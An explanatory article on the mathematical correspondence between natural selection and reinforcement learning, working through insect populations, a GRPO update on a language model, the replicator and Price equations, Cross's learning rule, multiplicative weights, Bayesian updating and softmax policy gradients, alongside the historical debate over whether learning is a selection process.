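# Reinforcement Learning and Natural Selection: How Far the Mathematical Correspondence Goes

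## What are natural selection and reinforcement learning?

Natural selection is the process by which some heritable variants become more common in a population because their carriers leave more surviving offspring. Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that make some behaviours more probable because those behaviours received a higher score. It is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

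Researchers in both fields have argued that natural selection and reinforcement learning share one mathematical form. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an equation for how training changes a language model's habits, and it matches one that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolving populations. How much this match means depends on what each term in the equation stands for.

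### Natural selection in numbers

Suppose a population has 100 insects, ten dark and ninety pale. They reproduce without mating and die after one breeding season, and offspring have their parent's colour. On average, a dark insect leaves three surviving offspring and a pale insect leaves two.

| Generation | Dark | Pale | Dark share | Relative fitness of dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 1.43 |
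| 1 | 30 | 180 | 14.3% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 90 | 360 | 20% | 1.36 |
| 3 | 270 | 720 | 27.3% | 1.32 |

Dark and pale are the two *types*: groups whose members are alike in the heritable feature under study. A type's *share* is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. Its *absolute fitness* is the number of surviving offspring one member can expect to leave over a life cycle, here three or two. Dividing that number by the population's average gives *relative fitness*, and Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, state the rule that connects it to shares:

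next share = present share × (absolute fitness ÷ average absolute fitness)

In generation 0 the average fitness is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. The relative fitness of dark insects is therefore 3 ÷ 2.1, or 1.43, and their share rises from 10% to 14.3%.

Pale insects double in number every generation, but their share of the population still falls. The relative fitness of dark insects also falls from row to row, although they breed at the same rate, because it is their fitness divided by the population average, which rises as they spread. Crowding limits every real population, so growth like this cannot last long. But if hunger kills the same fraction of each colour, it reduces their numbers without changing their shares, which is one reason population geneticists usually work with shares.

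"Relative fitness" has no single agreed meaning. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that laboratories calculate it in different ways, and that the choice can change which of two mutants ranks higher. For a comparison with learning, the most useful definition is a type's new share of the population divided by its old share, as in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*. This ratio averages one across the population, because the old shares and the new shares each add up to one. It also depends on the environment, so a dark insect may do well on dark bark and badly on pale bark.

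The textbook case of natural selection is the peppered moth. Its dark form became common in Britain during the industrial revolution and declined rapidly after 1970, as Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. The classical explanation is that birds overlook dark moths on sooty bark and spot them on clean bark. The biologist Michael Majerus set out to test this after critics attacked it. Biologists measure the strength of selection with a selection coefficient, the proportional gap in fitness between two forms. In the insect example, pale insects leave a third fewer offspring than dark ones, so the coefficient is 0.33. J. B. S. Haldane's estimate for the rise of the dark moth was almost the same, at 0.332. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* (2026) compares his estimate with an average of 0.113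 for the dark moth's later decline. Selection is often far weaker, as in the spittlebug, where the coefficient is between 0.01 and 0.02.

Natural selection requires *heredity*, the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents. If each insect's colour were random at birth, the next generation would be no darker however many offspring dark insects left. New types come from *mutation*, an error in the copying of genetic material. Most mutations are harmful or make no difference, and even a helpful one usually disappears, because its first few carriers may die young by bad luck. Haldane calculated that a single mutant with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of establishing itself, so an advantage of 5% gives it roughly one chance in ten.

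### A learner with three actions

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements of reinforcement learning: a policy, a reward, an environment, and a value function that estimates long-run returns. The simplest case does not need the value function, because each choice produces its reward immediately and has no later consequences.

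Suppose a learner repeatedly pulls one of three levers. Its *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each lever, here 50% for the first and 25% for each of the others. The *reward* is the score a pull earns, which is 2 for the first lever, 4 for the second and 0 for the third. The average reward under this policy is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 2. An action's *advantage* is its reward minus that average, so the three advantages are 0, +2 and −2.

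The learner stores adjustable numbers, called its *parameters*, and calculates the probabilities from them. In this example, each lever has one parameter, its score. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 0.69, 0 and 0 give about 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are about 50%, 25% and 25%. The scores can be any numbers, including negative ones, and the probabilities always add up to one.

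To improve, the learner needs to know which way to move each score. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the average reward rises as that parameter rises. For softmax scores the slope has a simple form, which *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses in its own three-action experiments:

slope for an action's score = the action's probability × its advantage

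The slopes are 0, +0.5 and −0.5. Adding them to the scores (a learning rate, or step size, of 1) changes the policy to about 47%, 39% and 14%, and the average reward rises from 2 to about 2.5. The first lever's probability falls by three percentage points, even though its advantage is zero, because the step is large. With very small steps, this drop nearly disappears.

A real learner cannot do this sum, because it sees only the reward of the lever it pulled. Policy-gradient methods estimate the slopes from samples. They try an action, compare its reward with a baseline such as the recent average, and make the action more probable if the reward was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy and leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend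 on the action.

### One GRPO update on a language model

A language model is also a policy. Given a prompt, it calculates a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, draws one token and repeats. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The parameters are the billions of connection weights the model uses to calculate the scores.

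Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method until then, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a second network to predict the baseline, and that network was often about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant choice for training reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

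Say the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model draws eight answers. Two are 408, which is right, and six are wrong. A checking program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The group's average is 0.25 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so its advantage is a rescaled estimate of the advantage defined above:

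- right answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

Following the change in probabilities exactly is impractical in a real model, but Soubki and colleagues also study a toy policy that keeps a separate score for every possible answer. In that setting each sampled answer adds its advantage, times the learning rate and divided by eight, to its own score. (A further term in their formula cancels here, because the eight advantages sum to zero.) If the model can give only four answers and the learning rate is 1, the update looks like this:

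| Answer | Probability before | Times drawn | Reward | Change in score | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 25% | 2 | 1 | +0.43 | 38.5% | 1.54 |
| 398 | 40% | 4 | 0 | −0.29 | 29.9% | 0.75 |
| 418 | 25% | 2 | 0 | −0.14 | 21.6% | 0.86 |
| 308 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 1.00 |

The last column is the probability after the update divided by the probability before.

The full method also limits the size of a change in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to change a sampled answer's probability further once its ratio has moved outside a set range around 1 in the intended direction. A penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, though Lambert notes that many training runs on checkable tasks now omit it. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

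*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 steps, the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Rule-based programs determined the rewards by comparing final answers in mathematics with known solutions and running computer code against test cases. The layout of an answer also affected its reward. Over the run, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

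### What corresponds to what

The calculation for the insects corresponds to the one for the answers if we treat all the answers the model might give to a prompt as the population.

| Natural selection | Reinforcement learning | Insects | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Output | Dark | 408 |
| Share of the population | Probability under the policy | 10%, then 14.3% | 25%, then 38.5% |
| Relative fitness (new share ÷ old share) | Probability ratio (new probability ÷ old probability) | 1.43 | 1.54 |

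The two quantities in the last row match exactly. Each is the ratio of a type's or output's fraction after one step to its fraction before, and each averages one when weighted by the old fractions. Soubki and colleagues base their derivation on this ratio.

Reward does not generally belong in that row, although the same paper loosely likens it to an individual's expected number of surviving descendants. In the multiplication example, three wrong answers all have a reward of 0, yet their ratios are 0.75, 0.86 and 1.00 because the model happened to draw one of them four times, another twice and the last not at all. The effect of a right answer also varies. Its reward is always 1, but its GRPO advantage is 2.65 if it is the only right answer among eight, 1 if half are right, and 0 if all are right, in which case the model learns nothing from the prompt. Doubling the learning rate would change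 every ratio in the group, except when all the answers are right, but it would not change any of the rewards.

Reward is one of several causes of the change in an output's probability. The others include chance in sampling, the other answers in the group and the details of the update rule. In a real network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so training on one prompt can also change the answers to another. Relative fitness, by contrast, is the size of the change itself, whatever caused it.

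The claim that learning and selection share a mathematical form divides into three narrower claims. The first is that certain learning rules change probabilities exactly as the replicator equation changes the shares of types in a population, with each type's share growing at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average. The second is that the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission, holds for a model in training as it does for a breeding population. The third is that small random mutations, filtered by selection, move a population up the fitness gradient on average, which makes evolution a noisy form of the gradient steps used in training.

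## Does learning meet the conditions for a selection process?

The claim that learning is a form of selection is older than any of these equations. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and timed their escapes. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) set out the *law of effect*. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more likely when the situation recurs, and those closely followed by discomfort become less likely. He wrote that an animal meets a difficulty with whatever responses its inherited and acquired nature supplies, and that the one that brings relief is "selected and connected more firmly" with that difficulty.

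In 1960 another American psychologist, Donald Campbell, generalized the idea as *blind variation and selective retention*. A process generates trials without information about which will work, a test sorts them, and a memory keeps those that pass. Simonton (2022) writes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell did not cite Darwin and never required the trials to be random. A search that scans a grid square by square is also blind if its order does not depend on where the target is. Campbell gave examples of blindness but no exact definition, so Simonton defines its opposite, "sightedness". The sightedness of an idea is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how readily the person produces it, how useful it turns out to be, and how far the person already knew that it would be useful. A lucky guess scores zero because the person did not already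 know that it would be useful.

The scheme does not depend on biology for its origin either. The philosopher Alexander Bain published a similar theory in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Simonton recounts that Darwin bought Bain's book but never read it. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, later recommended explanations of this form wherever one thing comes to fit another.

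The behaviourist B. F. Skinner linked learning to Darwin's theory in *Selection by Consequences* (1981), which treats natural selection, the shaping of an individual's behaviour and the evolution of cultures as three cases of one kind of cause, found only in living things and the machines they make. Skinner called learning from rewards and punishments *operant conditioning*. He explained that inherited behaviour works well only in conditions like those that shaped it, while operant conditioning lets an individual acquire behaviour that suits a new environment (Skinner, 1984, a reprint of the 1981 article).

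In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) looked for one definition that would cover evolution, the immune system and operant learning. They define selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, which causes some things to replicate more than others. The immune system fits this definition fairly easily, because cells that bind an invader multiply. Operant learning fits less easily, because a rewarded lever press does not reproduce.

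### Variation, differential reproduction and heredity

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual short test for natural selection. A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ (variation), if the differences affect how many offspring they leave (differential reproduction), and if offspring resemble their parents in these respects (heredity). Lewontin stated these conditions without mentioning genes, which is why people apply them to other things.

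Applying these conditions to learning requires a population. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* treats the animal's behaviours as that population, so learning changes the mix of behaviours as evolution changes the mix of insects. Variation is easy to find, since a cat in a box claws, bites and pushes, and a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. Learning can also use up variation, as when every answer that GRPO samples is right.

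In learning, the counterpart of differential reproduction is a difference in how often behaviours recur. Learning and natural selection can favour different behaviours, because the consequence that strengthens a behaviour need not help the animal survive or breed. Thorndike listed overeating and alcohol among the things that satisfy people but harm them.

Heredity is a harder condition for learning to meet. A dark insect's daughters are dark because she passed her genes to them, but a rat's lever press on Tuesday does not descend from Monday's press in that way. The rat's brain produced both presses, and they are linked by a change that Monday's reward left in the brain. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* accordingly lists "recurrence", a weaker requirement than replication, among the elements of an evolutionary process.

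Even when a behaviour recurs, we can still test whether its details carry over. Suppose a rat happens to press a lever with its left paw and gets food. If left-pawed presses then become more common, and not just presses in general, this detail has carried over much as a mutation passes to offspring. The learner with three levers fails this test because it stores one score per lever and cannot record how it pulled.

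Learning also depends on how soon the reward follows the action. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly if a door opened one second after it turned a button, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took 500 seconds to open. Natural selection doesn't require such close timing, since an insect's colour may save its life weeks before it breeds and its offspring still inherit the colour.

### Selectional and associative learning

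In their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto identify two features of the law of effect. Learning is *selectional* if the learner tries alternatives and compares their results, and *associative* if the learner ties what it finds to particular situations. They class natural selection as selectional but not associative. Supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with the right answers supplied, is associative but not selectional. Reinforcement learning in its full form is both.

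Supervised training on "17 × 24 = 408" raises the probability of 408 directly, without the model having to try any answers, whereas GRPO can reward 408 only after the model has sampled it. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has, in effect, its own population. The three-lever learner is selectional but doesn't learn to match actions to situations, because its situation never changes.

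Evolution can produce behaviour that depends on the situation. For example, natural selection can favour an inborn rule such as "freeze when a shadow passes". But selection acts on that rule through the total number of offspring its carriers leave, whereas a learner can correct its response to shadows from what happens when they pass.

Westerdale (2024), in *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference*, restates this contrast in terms of probability and finds a case where it disappears. A policy's probabilities are conditional on the situation, whereas a gene's frequency is unconditional because it is a share of the whole population. A step's unconditional frequency is its conditional probability multiplied by the frequency of the situation it starts from.

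Westerdale's learner moves between a finite number of states and collects a payoff in each. If the conditional probability of each step from a given state grows at a rate proportional to how much better that step is than the average step from that state, then the unconditional frequency of any sequence of steps grows at a rate proportional to the sequence's total value, which counts the above-average payoff before, during and after it. The converse also holds. These sequences spread through time just as strings of genes spread through a population in which reproductive rate is proportional to value.

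The theorem requires a learner that knows the exact value of every state and can adjust every step separately. Westerdale grants that no brain is big enough for that. If the value estimates are biased, sequences with high *estimated* value still spread as genes do, but the average payoff can fall.

### Five test cases

Whether a process meets Lewontin's conditions depends on how strictly one reads them. In the table, "persistence" means that a variant carries over by continuing to exist, without parents or offspring.

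| Case | Variation | Unequal success | Heredity | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sieve sorting pebbles | Yes | Yes | Persistence only | No |
| Bayesian updating | Yes | Yes | Persistence only | No |
| A table of action probabilities | Yes | Yes | Persistence only | No |
| One network changed by gradient steps | Among its outputs | Among its outputs | Partial | No |
| A population of networks, copied and mutated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

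A sieve lets small pebbles through and keeps large ones, so the average size of the pebbles left in it goes up. Shaking it again does not raise the average further, because the pebbles do not multiply and no new sizes appear.

Bayesian updating revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in, and its arithmetic matches that of the insects' shares. Hypotheses that predicted the evidence well gain probability at the expense of the others. Unlike the sieve, updating can continue as long as new evidence arrives. But it never adds a hypothesis to the list, and one that starts with a probability of zero stays there. A table of action probabilities has the same limits, and the learner may also take a long time to discover a good action that it rarely tries.

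Whether training a single network meets the conditions depends on what counts as the population. A population of networks would have only one member, so there would be neither variation nor differential reproduction. Both conditions hold if the population is instead the answers the network might give, and training samples several of them and compares them. Supervised training does not do this, so it fails the first condition, variation. Even under reinforcement learning, heredity is only partial, because the network does not store answers separately and the same weights carry all of them forward.

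The last case meets the conditions on any reading. Engineers test many networks, copy the better ones, make small random changes to the copies and test again. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) describe how this differs in practice from ordinary reinforcement learning, for biologists who want to model animals with distinct personalities. A single learner has one history and follows one reward gradient. A population can hold several strategies that score equally well, but its progress is slower and less certain. In some of their earlier simulations, populations settled into a range of equally good strategies. Nobody has yet tested whether the same variety would survive if each agent learned on its own.

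### Must anything be copied?

George Price wanted a theory of selection broad enough to cover every row of that table. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) explains that Price required only that the amounts of things in a later set depend non-randomly on some property those things had in an earlier set. Price told a friend that this described tuning a radio to a station as readily as evolution.

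John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, set stricter conditions. A *unit of evolution* must multiply, it must have heredity, meaning that like produces like, and its copying must be slightly inexact, or nothing new would ever appear. Fire multiplies but has no heredity, because its character depends on the fuel and not on the fire that lit it. A mule also fails to qualify, because it is alive but cannot multiply. Richard Dawkins introduced the related term *replicator*, which covers any entity that leaves copies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*.

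These two standards came into conflict over *Neural Darwinism* (1987), in which the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed that brains work by selection among groups of neurons. Development produces many groups with different wiring, and some respond better than others to a given stimulus. The connections inside those groups strengthen and connections in other groups weaken, so the successful groups respond more readily the next time.

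Francis Crick, who was by then working in neuroscience, reviewed Edelman's book and found no worthwhile analogy with natural selection in it. He accepted that one might describe the strengthening of connections as selection, but then almost every theory of neural networks would be a theory of selection. He also objected that the groups in Edelman's simulations emerged from a confused mass of connections, and thought "group formation" was a better name for this. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012) draws a similar line between neural selection and neural construction. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod thought the book's analogy was a good one, because groups differ, the differences affect how they respond, and the responses change how likely they are to respond again.

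Fernando and colleagues think the two reviewers meant different things by "selection". Edelman's groups satisfy Price's definition but not Maynard Smith's, because no group passes its wiring to another. The same is true of reinforcement learning, a search in which candidates compete for trials but transfer no information to one another. Showing that learning and natural selection follow the same equation does not settle whether learning is a selection process, since one can solve an equation for the growth of a population of molecules without copying any molecules.

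This seems right, and it means that Crick's complaint is partly justified. Price's sense of selection covers nearly all learning from feedback, so calling learning "selection" in that sense explains little on its own. But that sense is enough for the equations for changing shares, which need only a set of variants and a rule for how their shares change, and strengthening can supply the rule as well as copying can.

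Copying changes how a search proceeds. Fernando and colleagues imagine robots looking for the highest point in a mountain range. If the robots only compete, those on high ground get more turns to explore. If they can also copy, a robot on high ground recruits others to its position, and all of them explore from there. Copying also protects what a search has already found, because a population can try out a mutated copy while the original survives. A gradient step overwrites the network, so the earlier version is lost unless engineers have saved it.

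They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle under highly variable lighting. Each method searched for a good control network and choice of camera pixels, with a total of 8 million evaluations across repeated runs. A perfect score was 1, and random designs averaged about 0.02.

| Search method | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Population with copying and mutation, spread over a grid | 1.00 |
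| The same method without copying | 0.38 |
| Single searchers restarted from random points (five versions) | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The first two rows make a clean comparison because the methods differed only in copying. But this was one task, with noisy scores and few good solutions. All the methods relied on random mutations rather than gradients, so the result does not show that a population of copies would beat a policy-gradient method. Copying does not always win among blind searches either. On the Royal Road function, a test problem that researchers designed in the early 1990s to suit evolving populations, a lone hill-climber did better.

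### Animal behaviour as a breeding population

Some psychologists have tried to identify what the selection process in an animal might be. In *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, Simon and Hessen take up an older complaint that "learning" explains as little about behaviour as "evolution" explained about species before Darwin identified a mechanism.

In 2004, the psychologist J. J. McDowell published a computer program that models learning as a selection process. The program holds a population of possible behaviours, each represented by a string of binary digits, and emits one of them at each time step. If a reward follows, behaviours similar to the rewarded one are more likely to become parents. Their offspring combine the parents' digits, with occasional mutations. The virtual animals' response rate rose as rewards became more frequent and then levelled off, following a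 hyperbola, the same kind of curve that describes response rates in pigeons and rats.

In later work, McDowell and colleagues gave the virtual animals two alternatives that produced rewards at different rates. The ratio of responses followed the ratio of rewards raised to a power of about 0.8, close to what experimenters find in live animals. If one alternative produces rewards four times as often as the other, it gets about three times as many responses.

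These results show that a breeding population of behaviours can reproduce some well-established regularities, but they are weak evidence that brains contain such a population, because other mechanisms produce similar regularities. In 2006 Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung derived the simplest version of this relation, in which the two ratios are equal, from a model in which synapses change according to the covariance between reward and neural activity and nothing is copied. In later work by Loewenstein, such synapses lead to the replicator equation. Fernando and colleagues describe this as selection from a fixed stock, which generates nothing new.

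Matthias Borgstede's approach starts from Price's equation and does not require a breeding population. It treats food and other rewards as predictors of evolutionary fitness, and defines selection as the part of a change in behaviour that comes from the covariance between the behaviour and those predictors. Borgstede and Patrick Anselme applied this approach to data from a published experiment on learning in pigeons. They estimated selection effects on how the birds allocated their responses and on how fast and how accurately they responded. Because Price's equation is an identity, a change in behaviour can always be divided in this way, so the estimates alone cannot show that pigeons learn by selection. Predicting how a new group of birds will behave requires a further assumption about how strongly food changes behaviour, and an experiment could disprove that assumption.

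## When is a learning rule the same as the replicator equation?

Under every learning rule, each action has a relative fitness, defined as its new probability divided by its old one. The replicator equation is more restrictive, since it requires an action's growth to depend only on its reward and the average reward. Some learning rules satisfy this condition exactly, some satisfy it only on average and in small steps, and the usual policy gradient does not satisfy it at all.

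### The equation for a breeding population

Suppose each type in a population multiplies continuously at its own rate, so that a type with fitness f and n members gains f × n members per unit of time. Fitness here is a growth rate and not a count of offspring. A type's share is its number divided by the population's total, and a fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator. The numerator grows at f and the total grows at the average fitness, which gives the replicator equation:

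rate of change of a share = share × (fitness − average fitness)

According to *Why Learning Doesnt Add Up*, biologists Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed the replicator equation in 1978 for haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene.

If we compare two types, the average fitness cancels, and the ratio of their shares grows at a rate equal to the difference between their fitnesses. Two equally fit types therefore keep the same ratio. If fitnesses stay constant, the share of a type with fitness f at time t is proportional to its starting share times e^(ft).

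To get a learning rule, we read "share" as the probability of an action and "fitness" as its reward:

rate of change of a probability = probability × advantage

Consider a learner that has almost stopped using its best action. Its average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.255.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +0.745 | +0.00745 |
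| Middle | 0.49 | 0.5 | +0.245 | +0.12005 |
| Worst | 0.50 | 0 | −0.255 | −0.12750 |

At first the middle action gains far more probability than the best one, because it is already common. But relative to its current probability, the best action grows about three times as fast (74.5% per unit of time against 24.5%), and it eventually takes over. After about 7.8 units of time, the probabilities are 0.50 for the best action, 0.49 for the middle one and 0.01 for the worst.

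### Cross's learning rule

In 1973 the economist John Cross published a model of how people learn from payoffs, building on work by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller. The learner draws an action from its policy and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It then moves the probability p of the chosen action part of the way towards 1 and shrinks all the other probabilities to make room:

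- chosen action: p becomes p + αr(1 − p)
- every other action: p becomes p − αrp

The step size α sets how much one reward changes the action probabilities. This rule has no baseline, and a reward never makes the chosen action less likely. Yet its average change follows the replicator equation, because each action loses probability whenever another action is rewarded.

Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the calculation. An action with probability p is drawn a fraction p of the time and then gains αr(1 − p). Each rival, with its own probability and reward, is drawn in the remaining cases and costs the action α × p × the rival's reward. Adding these up, weighted by how often they happen:

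average change = αp × (r − pr − the rivals' rewards weighted by their probabilities) = αp × (r − average reward)

With a step size of 0.1, the learner picks the best action in the table on 1% of draws, and that action's probability rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.099. On 49% of draws the learner picks the middle action, and the best action's probability falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005. On the other 50% the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The average change is 0.01 × 0.099 − 0.49 × 0.0005 = 0.000745, which is the replicator rate of 0.00745 times the step size. A typical run looks very different from this average, because the best action's probability usually stays the same or falls slightly and only occasionally jumps.

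Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that as the step size α shrinks towards zero, the learner's random path converges to the deterministic solution of the replicator equation. The convergence holds over any fixed, finite stretch of time, where one unit of time contains 1/α draws. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates the theorem.

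One draw moves the policy by an amount proportional to α, but random errors partly cancel, so the total error from many draws grows only with the square root of their number. One unit of time has 1/α draws, so the error is of the order of α × √(1/α), or √α, which approaches zero as α does. A smaller step size requires more draws to cover the same time. With a step size of 0.001, the 7.8 units in the example take 7,800 draws. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners at this step size in three simple games, and their policies closely followed the paths that the equation predicts.

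The words "fixed, finite" matter because, as *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes, a Cross learner's policy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1, and at any fixed step size the learner can get stuck near the wrong one. Suppose one action always earns 1 and starts with a probability of 1%, while the only other action always earns 0.5. Each time the learner picks the worse action, the better one's probability shrinks by a fraction α/2, where α is the step size. At a step size of 0.1, the learner has an 82% chance of never trying the better action, however long it runs. That chance falls to about 13% at 0.01 and roughly two in a billion at 0.001. The replicator equation always converges to the better action from the same start.

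Small populations lose good mutants in much the same way, through bad luck while the mutants are rare. Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement* describes a related problem with Cross's model in games, which is that players are not guaranteed to learn to stay at an equilibrium even where each would do strictly worse by leaving it.

The theorem also depends on the details of the learning rule. In the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin give conditions under which the learning model has the replicator equation as its limit. Outside those conditions, the model also shows "probability matching", the tendency to choose options in proportion to how often they are rewarded instead of settling on the best one.

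### Multiplicative weights

Computer scientists reached the same equation from another direction. The *multiplicative weights* rule, also known as Hedge, multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηr), where r is the action's reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

next probability = probability × e^(ηr) ÷ average of e^(ηr)

This is the rule for the insects' shares, with e^(ηr) as absolute fitness. If η is 1 and the two rewards are the natural logarithms of 3 and 2, the probability of the action with the higher reward rises from 10% to 14.3%, 20% and then 27.3%, as the dark insects' share did. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) used the equivalence between Hedge and the replicator equation in discrete time, which was already well known.

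If rewards are fixed, this match is exact at any step size. The replicator solution multiplies each starting probability by e^(rt) before rescaling, so one multiplicative-weights step of size η gives the same probabilities as the replicator equation at time η. For the three-action learner, one step of size 1 and one unit of time under the replicator equation both give 2.0%, 60.5% and 37.5%. But multiplicative weights needs more information than Cross's rule because it uses the reward of every action at every step, while Cross's rule uses only the reward of the action taken.

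The match is no longer exact when rewards change as other players learn. When two learners play rock-paper-scissors, the replicator equation moves their policies in closed loops around the equilibrium, where both play each move a third of the time. Each discrete step overshoots the loop slightly. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, warn that such errors can carry the policies to the edge, where some moves have almost vanished. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 from a slightly uneven start. After 2,000 steps, one player's probability of playing rock had fallen from 40% to 14%, and the players' combined distance from equilibrium had grown more than thirtyfold, whereas the continuous equation would have kept it constant.

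Two rules with the same limit can therefore behave differently at realistic step sizes. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* compares three such rules in simple games where an option gets worse as more players choose it. A biological model of competition within a species settled down for all parameter values. A model of people imitating one another could be stable, unstable or chaotic when the steps were large.

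Exploration changes the equation. Q-learning stores an estimated value for each action, and a common version chooses actions by applying softmax to those estimates. In the limit of small steps, its policy follows the replicator equation plus a term that pulls the probabilities towards equality. This term works like mutation because it keeps reintroducing actions that selection is removing. Garrido-Merchán notes that the formula is exact for a version that updates all the values at once, and only approximate for ordinary Q-learning. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends this analysis to games in which actions change the environment.

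Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, show that plain Cross learning cannot settle on an equilibrium in which players mix several actions, and that in rock-paper-scissors it soon leaves the replicator equation's loop. They prove that adding a small pull towards a fixed mixture to Cross's rule makes the learners approach such equilibria in a broad class of games, although the learners end slightly off the exact equilibrium.

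### Bayes' rule as selection

Bayesian updating follows the same equation with a different quantity as fitness. The probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence is:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and the average is over all hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities before the observation.

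Suppose a coin came from one of two mints. Coins from the first land heads 60% of the time, coins from the second land heads 40% of the time, and we start with a 10% belief that the coin came from the first. If it lands heads, the average likelihood is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42, and our belief in the first mint rises to 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.42, or 14.3%. A second head raises it to 20%, and a third to 27.3%. These are the same as the dark insects' shares, because the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 is the same as the ratio of 3 to 2.

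Bayes' rule is therefore multiplicative weights with the logarithm of the likelihood as the reward and a step size of 1. A learner using multiplicative weights can choose a different step size, but Bayes' rule requires 1, because any other value would count each piece of evidence more or less than once. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting the evidence, whether or not believing it would be useful, whereas an action gains weight by earning reward.

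### Why the usual policy gradient is different

Most policies in machine learning use softmax. For these policies, as with the three levers, an ordinary policy-gradient step changes each action's score by the step size times the action's probability times its advantage. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this expression is the same as the replicator equation's. In the replicator equation, however, it gives the change in the action's *probability* rather than its *score*.

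Softmax turns changes in scores into changes in probabilities. A probability rises at a rate equal to itself times the difference between how fast its own score is rising and how fast scores are rising on average, weighted by probability. Hennes and colleagues combine the two steps:

rate of change = probability × (probability × advantage − average of probability × advantage)

In the three-action example, the scores change at rates of 0.00745, 0.12005 and −0.1275. Their average, weighted by the probabilities, is −0.00485. The best action's probability therefore grows at a rate of 0.01 × (0.00745 + 0.00485), or about 0.00012.

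| Action | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient | How many times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (1%) | +0.00745 | +0.00012 | 61 |
| Middle (49%) | +0.120 | +0.061 | 2.0 |
| Worst (50%) | −0.128 | −0.061 | 2.1 |

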